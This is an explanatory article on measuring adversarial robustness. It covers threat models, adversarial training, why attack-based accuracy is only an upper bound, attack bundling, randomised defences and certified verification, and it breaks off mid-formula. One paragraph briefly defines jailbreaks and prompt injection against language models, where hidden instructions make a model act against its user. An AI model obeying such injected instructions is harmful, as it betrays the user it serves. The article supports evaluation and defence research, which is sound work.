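# Why attack-based robustness scores are only upper bounds, and how stronger attacks outdate them

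## Adversarial inputs, defences and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model and counting how often its outputs stay correct, which gives only an upper bound on its true robustness. Most of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, where what an attacker may do is easy to specify in numbers. Researchers later applied the same terms to language models, which they fit less well.

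### Image classifiers and their test images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on labelled pictures until the network produces the right labels. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Developers then test it on pictures they held back from training. The share it labels correctly is its accuracy, or "clean" accuracy when it must be distinguished from accuracy under attack.

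Most test results come from two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, so attacks on them take little compute. ImageNet is a far larger collection of ordinary photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

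### Adversarial inputs

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. To a person, the altered picture looks the same as the original. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the images reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview written for radiologists.

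The altered panda is an adversarial input, meaning an input changed within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The research literature mostly calls this an "adversarial example". The limits are usually very tight. A colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255, the most common limit for CIFAR-10, means that the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The limit is written as a fraction because software usually rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The change to the panda picture was even smaller, about one level.

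Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to an input can fool a network. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and even a CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction that increases the network's error for each input number, and moves every number by ε in that direction. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects mostly cancel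 out.

Two groups independently discovered in 2013 how to find adversarial inputs by gradient-based optimisation, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One group wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". The other wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017). Researchers had already shown by 2004 how to slip messages past simple spam filters.

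### Perturbation sets and threat models

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, so any claim of robustness needs a list of permitted moves. For images that list is the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of an input that the rules allow. With a limit of ε on every number, the perturbation set of an image *x* is

$$S(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i\,\}.$$

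Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it restricts the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall length of the change instead, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

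These values are conventions, but the correct label must stay the same throughout the set, because otherwise a "wrong" answer may not be an error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every number by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier can label.

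The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to label malware as harmless and has no use for making it label harmless software as malware.

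What an attacker can change depends on the type of input. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot easily delete it. An attacker's capabilities also depend on the available computing time or the number of queries allowed to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break.

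Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the full list of scores or just the final answer. Nasr and colleagues treat these as separate settings because an attacker can use the scores to see how close a failed attempt came. Intermediate cases are called grey-box access. Biggio and colleagues tested one in which the attacker knows the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a stand-in, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that this can work, as many of the images they had built to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained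 on different data.

Most tests of image classifiers assume white-box access, though few real attackers have it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

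A threat model also settles what counts as breaking a defence. If the designers claim robustness to changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.5, an attack that needs a length of 2 does not refute the claim, though it may still show that the claim was too narrow to be of much use. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change limits in general match real threats poorly. An attacker painting on a road sign, for example, has no reason to keep each pixel within 8 levels of its original value. They still defend the limits as a precisely defined exercise, because a model that fails even under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although a model that passes may fail there too.

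### Defences and adversarial training

A defence is any change to a model, its training or the system around it that is meant to reduce failures under a given threat model. Some defences clean up the input before it reaches the classifier, and others try to detect and reject altered inputs. Many looked strong when they were published, but better attacks soon broke them.

Adversarial training has held up better than most. Developers attack the model while they are training it, and train it on the altered pictures with the correct labels attached. As the model changes, they keep producing fresh attacks against its current state. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea down as two nested problems:

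$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner part is the attacker's task of finding the most damaging allowed version of each picture, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible on those versions. In practice nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so developers use the result of an attack instead.

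Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the large CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under the strongest attack they tried, at 8 levels, the adversarially trained version still labelled 45.8% of the test pictures correctly.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

That 45.8% is a robust accuracy, a term used for two quantities that are easy to confuse. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. This true robust accuracy is usually unknown. The worst-case error is one minus this figure, which is the share of test pictures that the model mislabels under at least one allowed change. It includes pictures that the model mislabels when they are unchanged, because leaving a picture unchanged is also allowed.

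Researchers report measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack. This figure depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks on the same trained network, with the same limit on how much each picture could be changed. The network correctly labelled 56.1% of the pictures after a one-step attack, 50.0% after a seven-step attack and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack.

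Attack success rate is the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 4,000 of those. Measured robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 44% if the attacker tries only the pictures that the model originally labelled correctly, which is common but not universal. The rate also means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates across different attacker capabilities or goals, because they measure different risks.

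For language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the usual measure is attack success rate, and most tests cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. Neither has a natural counterpart to the 8-level limit, because the attacker can usually write any text. Whether an answer counts as forbidden is also often a matter of judgement.

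### Why the worst allowed input counts

Ordinary testing measures how a model does on average, which is appropriate for many purposes. *RobustBench*, for example, has a separate leaderboard for naturally occurring damage to images, where nobody is trying to cause an error and the score is an average over types of damage. An attacker, however, searches for inputs that cause errors. If one in a billion altered versions of a picture defeats the classifier, and the attacker can find it, the other versions offer no protection. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about high-stakes uses in general. A model with a low average error can still fail arbitrarily badly on a given input, and in some settings a single failure is too many.

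The two kinds of test can give very different results. Szegedy and colleagues covered MNIST digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Random trials are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, so in practice cannot tell it from a system that never fails.

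Testing every allowed input is also impossible. At a limit of 8 levels, each number in an image can take up to 17 values, from 8 below the original to 8 above. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so it has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a figure with 3,780 digits. For text, an attacker who may add just 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10 to the power of 100 possibilities. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) attributes much of the difficulty of defence to the fact that a model has to give good outputs for every possible input but only ever encounters a very small share of them.

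Cleverer exact methods help for small networks but do not scale to large ones. Croce and colleagues note that under these limits the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Testers therefore use attacks instead, such as projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the model's error while staying inside the perturbation set. Such an attack tries only a few dozen or a few thousand of the possible versions of each picture.

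## What a failed attack does and does not prove

If an attack finds an altered picture within the perturbation set that the classifier mislabels, that picture proves the model is not robust there. If the attack fails, either the set contains no such picture or the attack did not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes an attack as a search procedure and warns that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

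### Why an attack can only understate the error

Take a test picture *x* with correct label *y*. Let *e*(*x*′, *y*) equal 1 if the model mislabels the version *x*′ and 0 if it labels it correctly. The worst-case error is then

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} e(x', y)\Big].$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one allowed version fools the model and 0 if none does, and the expectation averages this over the pictures. An attack *A* takes each picture and returns a single version of it, *A*(*x*), so the error it measures is

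$$R_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[e(A(x), y)\big].$$

Because *A*(*x*) belongs to *S*(*x*), its error cannot exceed the largest error in the set. If the attack succeeds, both numbers are 1. If it fails, the measured error is 0, while the maximum may be either 0 or 1. The measured error is therefore never too high on any picture, so it cannot be too high on average:

$$R_A \le R, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad 1 - R_A \ge 1 - R.$$

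The second inequality means that measured robust accuracy is never below true robust accuracy. This holds for any attack that stays inside the perturbation set. Even an attack that returns every picture unchanged gives a valid upper bound, the clean accuracy, though that bound is nearly useless.

The same reasoning applies when researchers measure the smallest change that fools a model. If an attack succeeds with a change of 5 levels, the smallest change that fools the model is at most 5 levels. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) prefer this distance to accuracy at a fixed limit because it retains more information (*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*). A model fooled only by changes close to the limit and a model fooled by the slightest change can both score 0% at the limit, but their distances differ greatly.

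Proofs of robustness, which a later section explains, bound each quantity from the other side.

| Quantity | What a valid attack gives | What a sound proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| True robust accuracy | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| Smallest harmful change | Upper bound | Lower bound |

An attack gives an upper bound on accuracy, and therefore a lower bound on error. People often mistakenly call this an "upper bound on error", which would require a proof. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) does the conversion correctly by subtracting a proven upper bound on error from 100% to get a lower bound on robustness.

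The true worst-case error is known for a few small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used an exact solver that, given enough time, either finds an altered image that the network misclassifies or proves that none exists within the allowed limit. For one MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the true worst-case error was 4.38%. Attacks using projected gradient descent had found an error of 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had guaranteed only that the error was at most 5.82%.

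The gaps were much wider for a network of the same design trained and tested at a limit of 0.4. The attack found an error of 39.22%, the true figure was 48.98%, and the earlier proof gave 62.49%. Anyone relying on the attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 60.8% when the true figure was 51.0%. The developers had trained both networks in a way that makes proofs easier, so these gaps are weak evidence of how wide they would be on larger networks.

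### Combining attacks picture by picture

Suppose a tester runs two attacks, *A* and *B*, on the same pictures. The tester can count a picture as broken if either attack breaks it, which gives the error

$$R_{A,B} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\max\{e(A(x), y),\ e(B(x), y)\}\big].$$

The combined error is at least as high as the error from either attack alone, but it cannot exceed *R*, because both altered pictures lie inside the perturbation set. So for a fixed model, set of pictures and threat model, the best-known robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as attacks are added.

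Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and contrasts it with two common ways of reporting results. The first lists the error under each attack separately, which can make a defence look strong because it resists most of the attacks. The second reports only the most successful attack, which is better but can still understate the error badly. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 pictures, the most successful attack shows an error of only 1%, yet an attacker who can choose the attack for each picture breaks all of them. With more pictures and attacks, the understatement approaches 100 percentage points.

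Running one attack from several random starting points is also a form of bundling. When robustness is measured as a distance, bundling means keeping the smallest harmful change that any attack found for each picture. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the result the attack frontier. This frontier depends on the attacks in the pool, and a new attack can move it closer to the true distances.

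Newer, lower scores should therefore replace older ones. If a defence was published with a score of 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want future papers to report 80%, because the original result is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures. Attack A breaks 300 of the 900, leaving 600, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Attack B breaks 250 of the 900, which on its own gives a weaker bound of 65%. But 100 of those 250 are pictures that A missed, so only 500 survive both attacks and the bound falls to 50%.

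A proof method then shows that, for 350 of the surviving pictures, no allowed change can cause an error, so true robust accuracy on these 1,000 pictures is at least 35%.

| Status of the picture | Number |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled without any change | 100 |
| Broken by A or B | 400 |
| Undecided | 150 |
| Covered by a proof | 350 |

The true robust accuracy lies between 35% and 50%, so the worst-case error lies between 50% and 65%. These results can't narrow either range further. A better attack may break some of the 150 undecided pictures, and a better proof may show that some are robust. No picture can be both broken and proven robust unless the attack's success is invalid or the proof contains a mistake.

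The 1,000 pictures are also only a sample of those the classifier might meet. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* randomly chosen pictures, the usual 95% margin is about

$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or about 3 percentage points for *p* = 50% and *n* = 1,000. With 10,000 pictures it shrinks to 1 point. The undecided gap does not shrink in this way. If the same attacks and proofs leave about 15% of pictures undecided, 10,000 pictures will simply include about 1,500 undecided ones. Only better attacks or better proofs can close the gap.

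Both kinds of uncertainty matter when generalising to new pictures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof of this kind covers only the inputs the prover examined. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range in the example from 35–50% to roughly 32–53%.

Researchers often have to test slow attacks on small samples. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. By the formula above, its robust accuracies have margins of error of up to about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet.

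### Obscurity to the attack

Uesato and colleagues gave the distance between the truth and the measurement a name. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures. When risk simply counts errors, this is

$$\text{Obscurity}(A) = R - R_A.$$

A model has high obscurity if it has many adversarial inputs that the attack fails to find.

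In ordinary testing, the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The test computes the loss on each picture exactly, and although a sample may contain too many easy or hard pictures, these errors cancel out as it grows. An attack estimates the worst-case loss on each picture, and its estimate is either right or too low. These errors can't cancel because they all go in the same direction, so the measured risk is biased downward at any sample size.

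Researchers usually cannot compute obscurity exactly, because it depends on the unknown *R*. But a second attack that finds more failures gives a minimum for it, since *R* is at least as large as the error the second attack measures. Uesato and colleagues used this to examine five defences. For each, they first repeated the kind of attack its designers had used, under standardised conditions, and then ran a stronger one. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 levels on ImageNet.

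| Defence | Test pictures | Accuracy under original type of attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Obscurity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Under 10% | Over 65 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Just under 47% | Over 0 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet | 36% | Under 1% | Over 35 |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | 75 |

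The guided denoiser is a network that cleans up each picture before the classifier sees it. It won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks that had no access to the model. Its designers' "white-box" test used pictures altered to fool the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which cut accuracy from 75% to 0%. Because every picture was misclassified, no stronger attack could lower accuracy further, and the obscurity figure of 75 points is exact for the pictures tested.

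PixelDefend also cleans up pictures, by moving them towards images that a separate generative model rates as highly probable. The long clean-up process leaves an attacker with almost no usable gradient. Uesato and colleagues got round this with SPSA, which estimates which way to move by comparing the defended model's scores at pairs of nearby points. The resulting robustness figure of under 10% is still only an upper bound. They noted that the attack took a lot of computation, and that more might find further adversarial inputs.

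The generative model was also tested as a detector, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures. It caught 99.7% of the altered pictures when the attack ignored the detector, and none when the attack took it into account.

With adversarial training, by contrast, SPSA left accuracy at 51%, higher than the 47% under projected gradient descent, and broke only 0.2% of pictures that the gradient attack had missed. Combining the two attacks therefore lowers the bound by only about 0.2 points. The two attacks search in quite different ways but found nearly the same failures, which is some evidence that few others exist, though both could be missing the same inputs. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive".

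They had chosen the other four defences partly because they expected them to have high obscurity. The table therefore shows how large the gap can be, but not how often published defences have one.

### Testing the attack itself

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by planting adversarial inputs in a slightly modified model and checking whether the attack finds them.

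To test an attack, researchers sample altered versions of each test picture, some from well inside the perturbation set and others from its edge. They keep the whole network except its last layer, which they replace with a new one trained to sort the versions into two classes, "inside" and "edge". They skip the picture if the new layer cannot separate the samples perfectly. The original picture counts as "inside", so every sampled edge version is an adversarial input. If the original attack finds no version that changes the label, the attack is at fault. The researchers also run a random search with about the same number of tries, because a test that random guessing can pass reveals little about the attack.

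Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% and applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which could be broken by stronger attacks. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack found a planted input for only 4% of pictures. The evaluation code had let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After the team fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

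The test is most useful for ruling evaluations out, because if an attack cannot find failures known to exist, its not finding others is no reason to believe that there are none. Passing the test does not show that an attack is strong enough. Two of the flawed evaluations passed, one because the test was too easy for that defence and the other because of a mistake that the test cannot detect.

### When the upper bound is invalid

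Some evaluation mistakes only loosen the upper bound, while others invalidate it. The undetected mistake just mentioned only loosened it. The attack pushed each picture away from the label the model had predicted rather than from the correct label. On pictures that the model already mislabelled, this sometimes corrected the error. The measured accuracy was far too high, but it was still a valid upper bound. Testers can avoid this problem by always counting a picture as a failure for the model if the model mislabels the original.

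The bound fails if the tester counts invalid successes. The change to a picture may exceed the limit, or may be so large that the original label is no longer correct. With language models, an automated judge may mistake a harmless answer for a forbidden one. Suppose 50 of the 400 broken pictures in the worked example had changes of 9 levels when the limit was 8, and no valid attack broke them. The evidence would then support a bound of only 55%, and the true robust accuracy could be 53% despite the reported 50%. The tester must also score the altered pictures on the model the claim is about, with every part of the defence in place.

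An attack result and a proof give upper and lower bounds on the same quantity only if they use the same perturbation set and the same inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two for a system that detects malicious network traffic. The paper's attacks have an ℓ∞ limit, while its guarantees use an ℓ2 limit of the same numerical size, and the ℓ2 limit allows far fewer changes. The attack figures also count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the guarantees count all inputs. The paper therefore presents the comparison as a consistency check and does not claim that the guarantee covers the attacks.

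In the worked example, counting only the 900 pictures the model classified correctly before the attack would raise the attack-based score from 50% to 56% and overstate its gap to the certified 35% by 6 points.

The lower end of the range also needs a proof. CLEVER, a widely used score, uses random samples to estimate how far an image can change before the classifier's label for it changes. Siedel and colleagues point out that this estimate carries no guarantee, so when they pair CLEVER with attacks, only the upper bound from the attacks is certain.

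### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add random noise or resize the picture by a random amount each time they run, so the same altered picture may fool the model on one run and not on the next. "The model labels this picture correctly" then no longer has a single meaning, and testers have to decide which quantity they are bounding.

A randomised model's accuracy under attack can mean the chance that it is right on a single run, or the chance that it is right on every try an attacker makes. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two can differ widely. If the model labels an input correctly with probability *p* on each independent run, the probability that it is right on all *N* runs is *p* to the power *N*. At *p* = 90%, this falls to 35% after ten tries. The paper also compares a randomised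 defence with a version that reused the same noise on every run. Repeated tries steadily lowered the accuracy of the randomised version but didn't affect the fixed one.

Combining attacks picture by picture can therefore mislead when the classifier is randomised. A tester who runs 20 attacks and counts a picture as broken after any single error gives the attacker at least 20 tries. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which describes a randomised classifier that can refuse to answer, notes that even an unaltered picture is likely to be rejected at least once if the tester runs it often enough. A score from such repeated tries may fairly measure robustness to a persistent attacker, but it is not a valid bound on single-run accuracy. Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered picture that works best for the attacker on average over several runs. The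 tester can then score that picture on new runs.

Du and colleagues take a third approach for defences that clean up pictures through a long random process. They define the model's answer as the one it would give if its scores were averaged over infinitely many runs, and approximate this by averaging 50 runs. They save an attack's altered pictures and then score them on fresh runs, so that one lucky run does not count as a success.

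They applied this to DiffAttack, an earlier attack on such a defence, whose original paper reported a robust accuracy of 46.88%. When they ran DiffAttack on their own test pictures, accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh run per picture and 61.57% with 50. Some of the difference from the original figure may come from the choice of pictures. Their own attack, which computes exact gradients where DiffAttack approximates them, lowered the 50-run figure to 42.75%. The earlier evaluation thus overcounted the attack's successes and also missed real failures of the defence, and these two errors partly offset each other.

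Randomness also adds noise to the score. Du and colleagues evaluated the same defence three times on the same 60 pictures. With one run per picture, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%; with 50 runs per picture, it was 55%, 57% and 58%. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), how best to treat randomness in these tests is still under debate. Carlini and colleagues ask designers at least to state in the threat model what the attacker knows about the randomness. Designers can reasonably assume that the attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers but not what the next draw will be.

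## How certified guarantees bound the error from above

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set makes a model mislabel a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which someone has found such a proof. If the proofs are sound, one minus this share is an upper bound on worst-case error.

Most proofs concern the margin, written *m*, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The label stays correct as long as the margin is above zero, so the model is robust on a picture *x* if

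$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} m(x') > 0.$$

An attack tries particular versions of the picture, and the lowest margin it finds is never below the true minimum. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, computes a number that is never above the true minimum. If that number is positive, the picture is certified. If it is negative, the picture may still be robust, because the number may be too low.

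*SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), classifies verifiers as complete or incomplete, and as deterministic or probabilistic. A complete verifier certifies every picture that has no adversarial input, while an incomplete one may miss some of them. A deterministic verifier never certifies a picture wrongly, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability chosen in advance.

### Interval bound propagation

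The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) let each input number vary by up to ε in either direction, then compute, layer by layer, the range into which each later number must fall.

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights *W* and adds constants *b*. If the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths *r*, the output ranges have

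$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| is the table with all minus signs removed. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Since a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, the verifier can apply it to the two ends of each range. At the last layer it subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong label from the lowest possible score of the correct one. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

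The method is sound but often far too pessimistic. Suppose a tiny network has a single input *x*, which the attacker may set anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and its margin is

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Since *x* is never negative here, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the margin is always (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. The network is robust. Interval bounds give a different answer:

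| Range of *x* | Range of ReLU(*x* + 1) | Range of ReLU(*x*) | Lower bound on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.75 to 2.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 |

Over the full range the bound is −0.5, so the input stays undecided. The calculation combines the lowest value of the first term, at *x* = 0, with the highest value of the second, at *x* = 1.5, although *x* cannot be both at once. Splitting the range at 0.75 reduces this mismatch and gives a bound of 0.25 on each half. The halves together cover every allowed *x*, so the input is proven safe. A piece of width *w* gives a bound of 1 − *w*, so splitting the range into any pieces narrower than 1 would also prove the input safe.

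In a deep network such mismatches build up from layer to layer, and for an ordinarily trained network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore train with a loss that combines the usual error on the unaltered picture with the error on the worst scores that the intervals allow. They start at ε = 0 and raise it slowly, because training is otherwise unstable. As the network adapts, the crude bound becomes fairly accurate for it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reduced the proven upper bound on error from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%, a certified accuracy of 32.04%.

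### Complete verification

Splitting the input works for a single input number, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would produce 2 to the power of 3,072 pieces. Verifiers for image networks usually split on the ReLUs instead. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its lowest margin exactly. Checking every combination of states gives a complete answer, but a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2 to the power of *n* combinations.

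*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed adversarial input can be checked quickly by running the network, but finding one or proving that none exists is NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, so particular networks may be much easier to verify.

Reluplex takes advantage of this. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by temporarily allowing mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, which it fixes one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination would have meant checking about 10^90 cases. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft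 is far enough away. Still, finding the smallest harmful change for one input of such a network can take several hours.

Integer programming is another route. Suppose interval bounds show that a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. The solver represents its output *y* by a switch *a*, which is 0 or 1, and the conditions

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

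These constraints force *y* = *z* when *a* = 1 and *y* = 0 when *a* = 0. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no switch. Both ReLUs in the worked example have such inputs, so an integer-programming solver would find the exact margin of 1 without splitting the problem into cases.

If *a* can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve. The output *y* can then lie anywhere in a triangle above the true ReLU curve, so the minimum margin is the same or lower. This linear relaxation gives an incomplete verifier. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine the approaches by computing linear bounds quickly, splitting in two any case the bounds leave undecided, and repeating.

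A complete verifier often runs out of time. Gowal and colleagues allowed 10 minutes per picture, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted the picture as attackable if that failed too. This keeps the upper bound on error valid, though it may be too high.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, not its internal workings. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, *g*, from any classifier *f*. To label a picture, *g* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs *f* on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to *g*.

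Suppose *f* gives noisy copies of a picture the label A with probability *p*_A and the runner-up label with probability *p*_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* returns A for every altered picture within the ℓ2 distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When the two probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). With σ = 0.5, a *p*_A of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

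The proof looks for the worst *f* that is consistent with these probabilities. If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ as well, and the two clouds largely overlap when δ is small compared with σ. In the two-label case, the *f* that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of A then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

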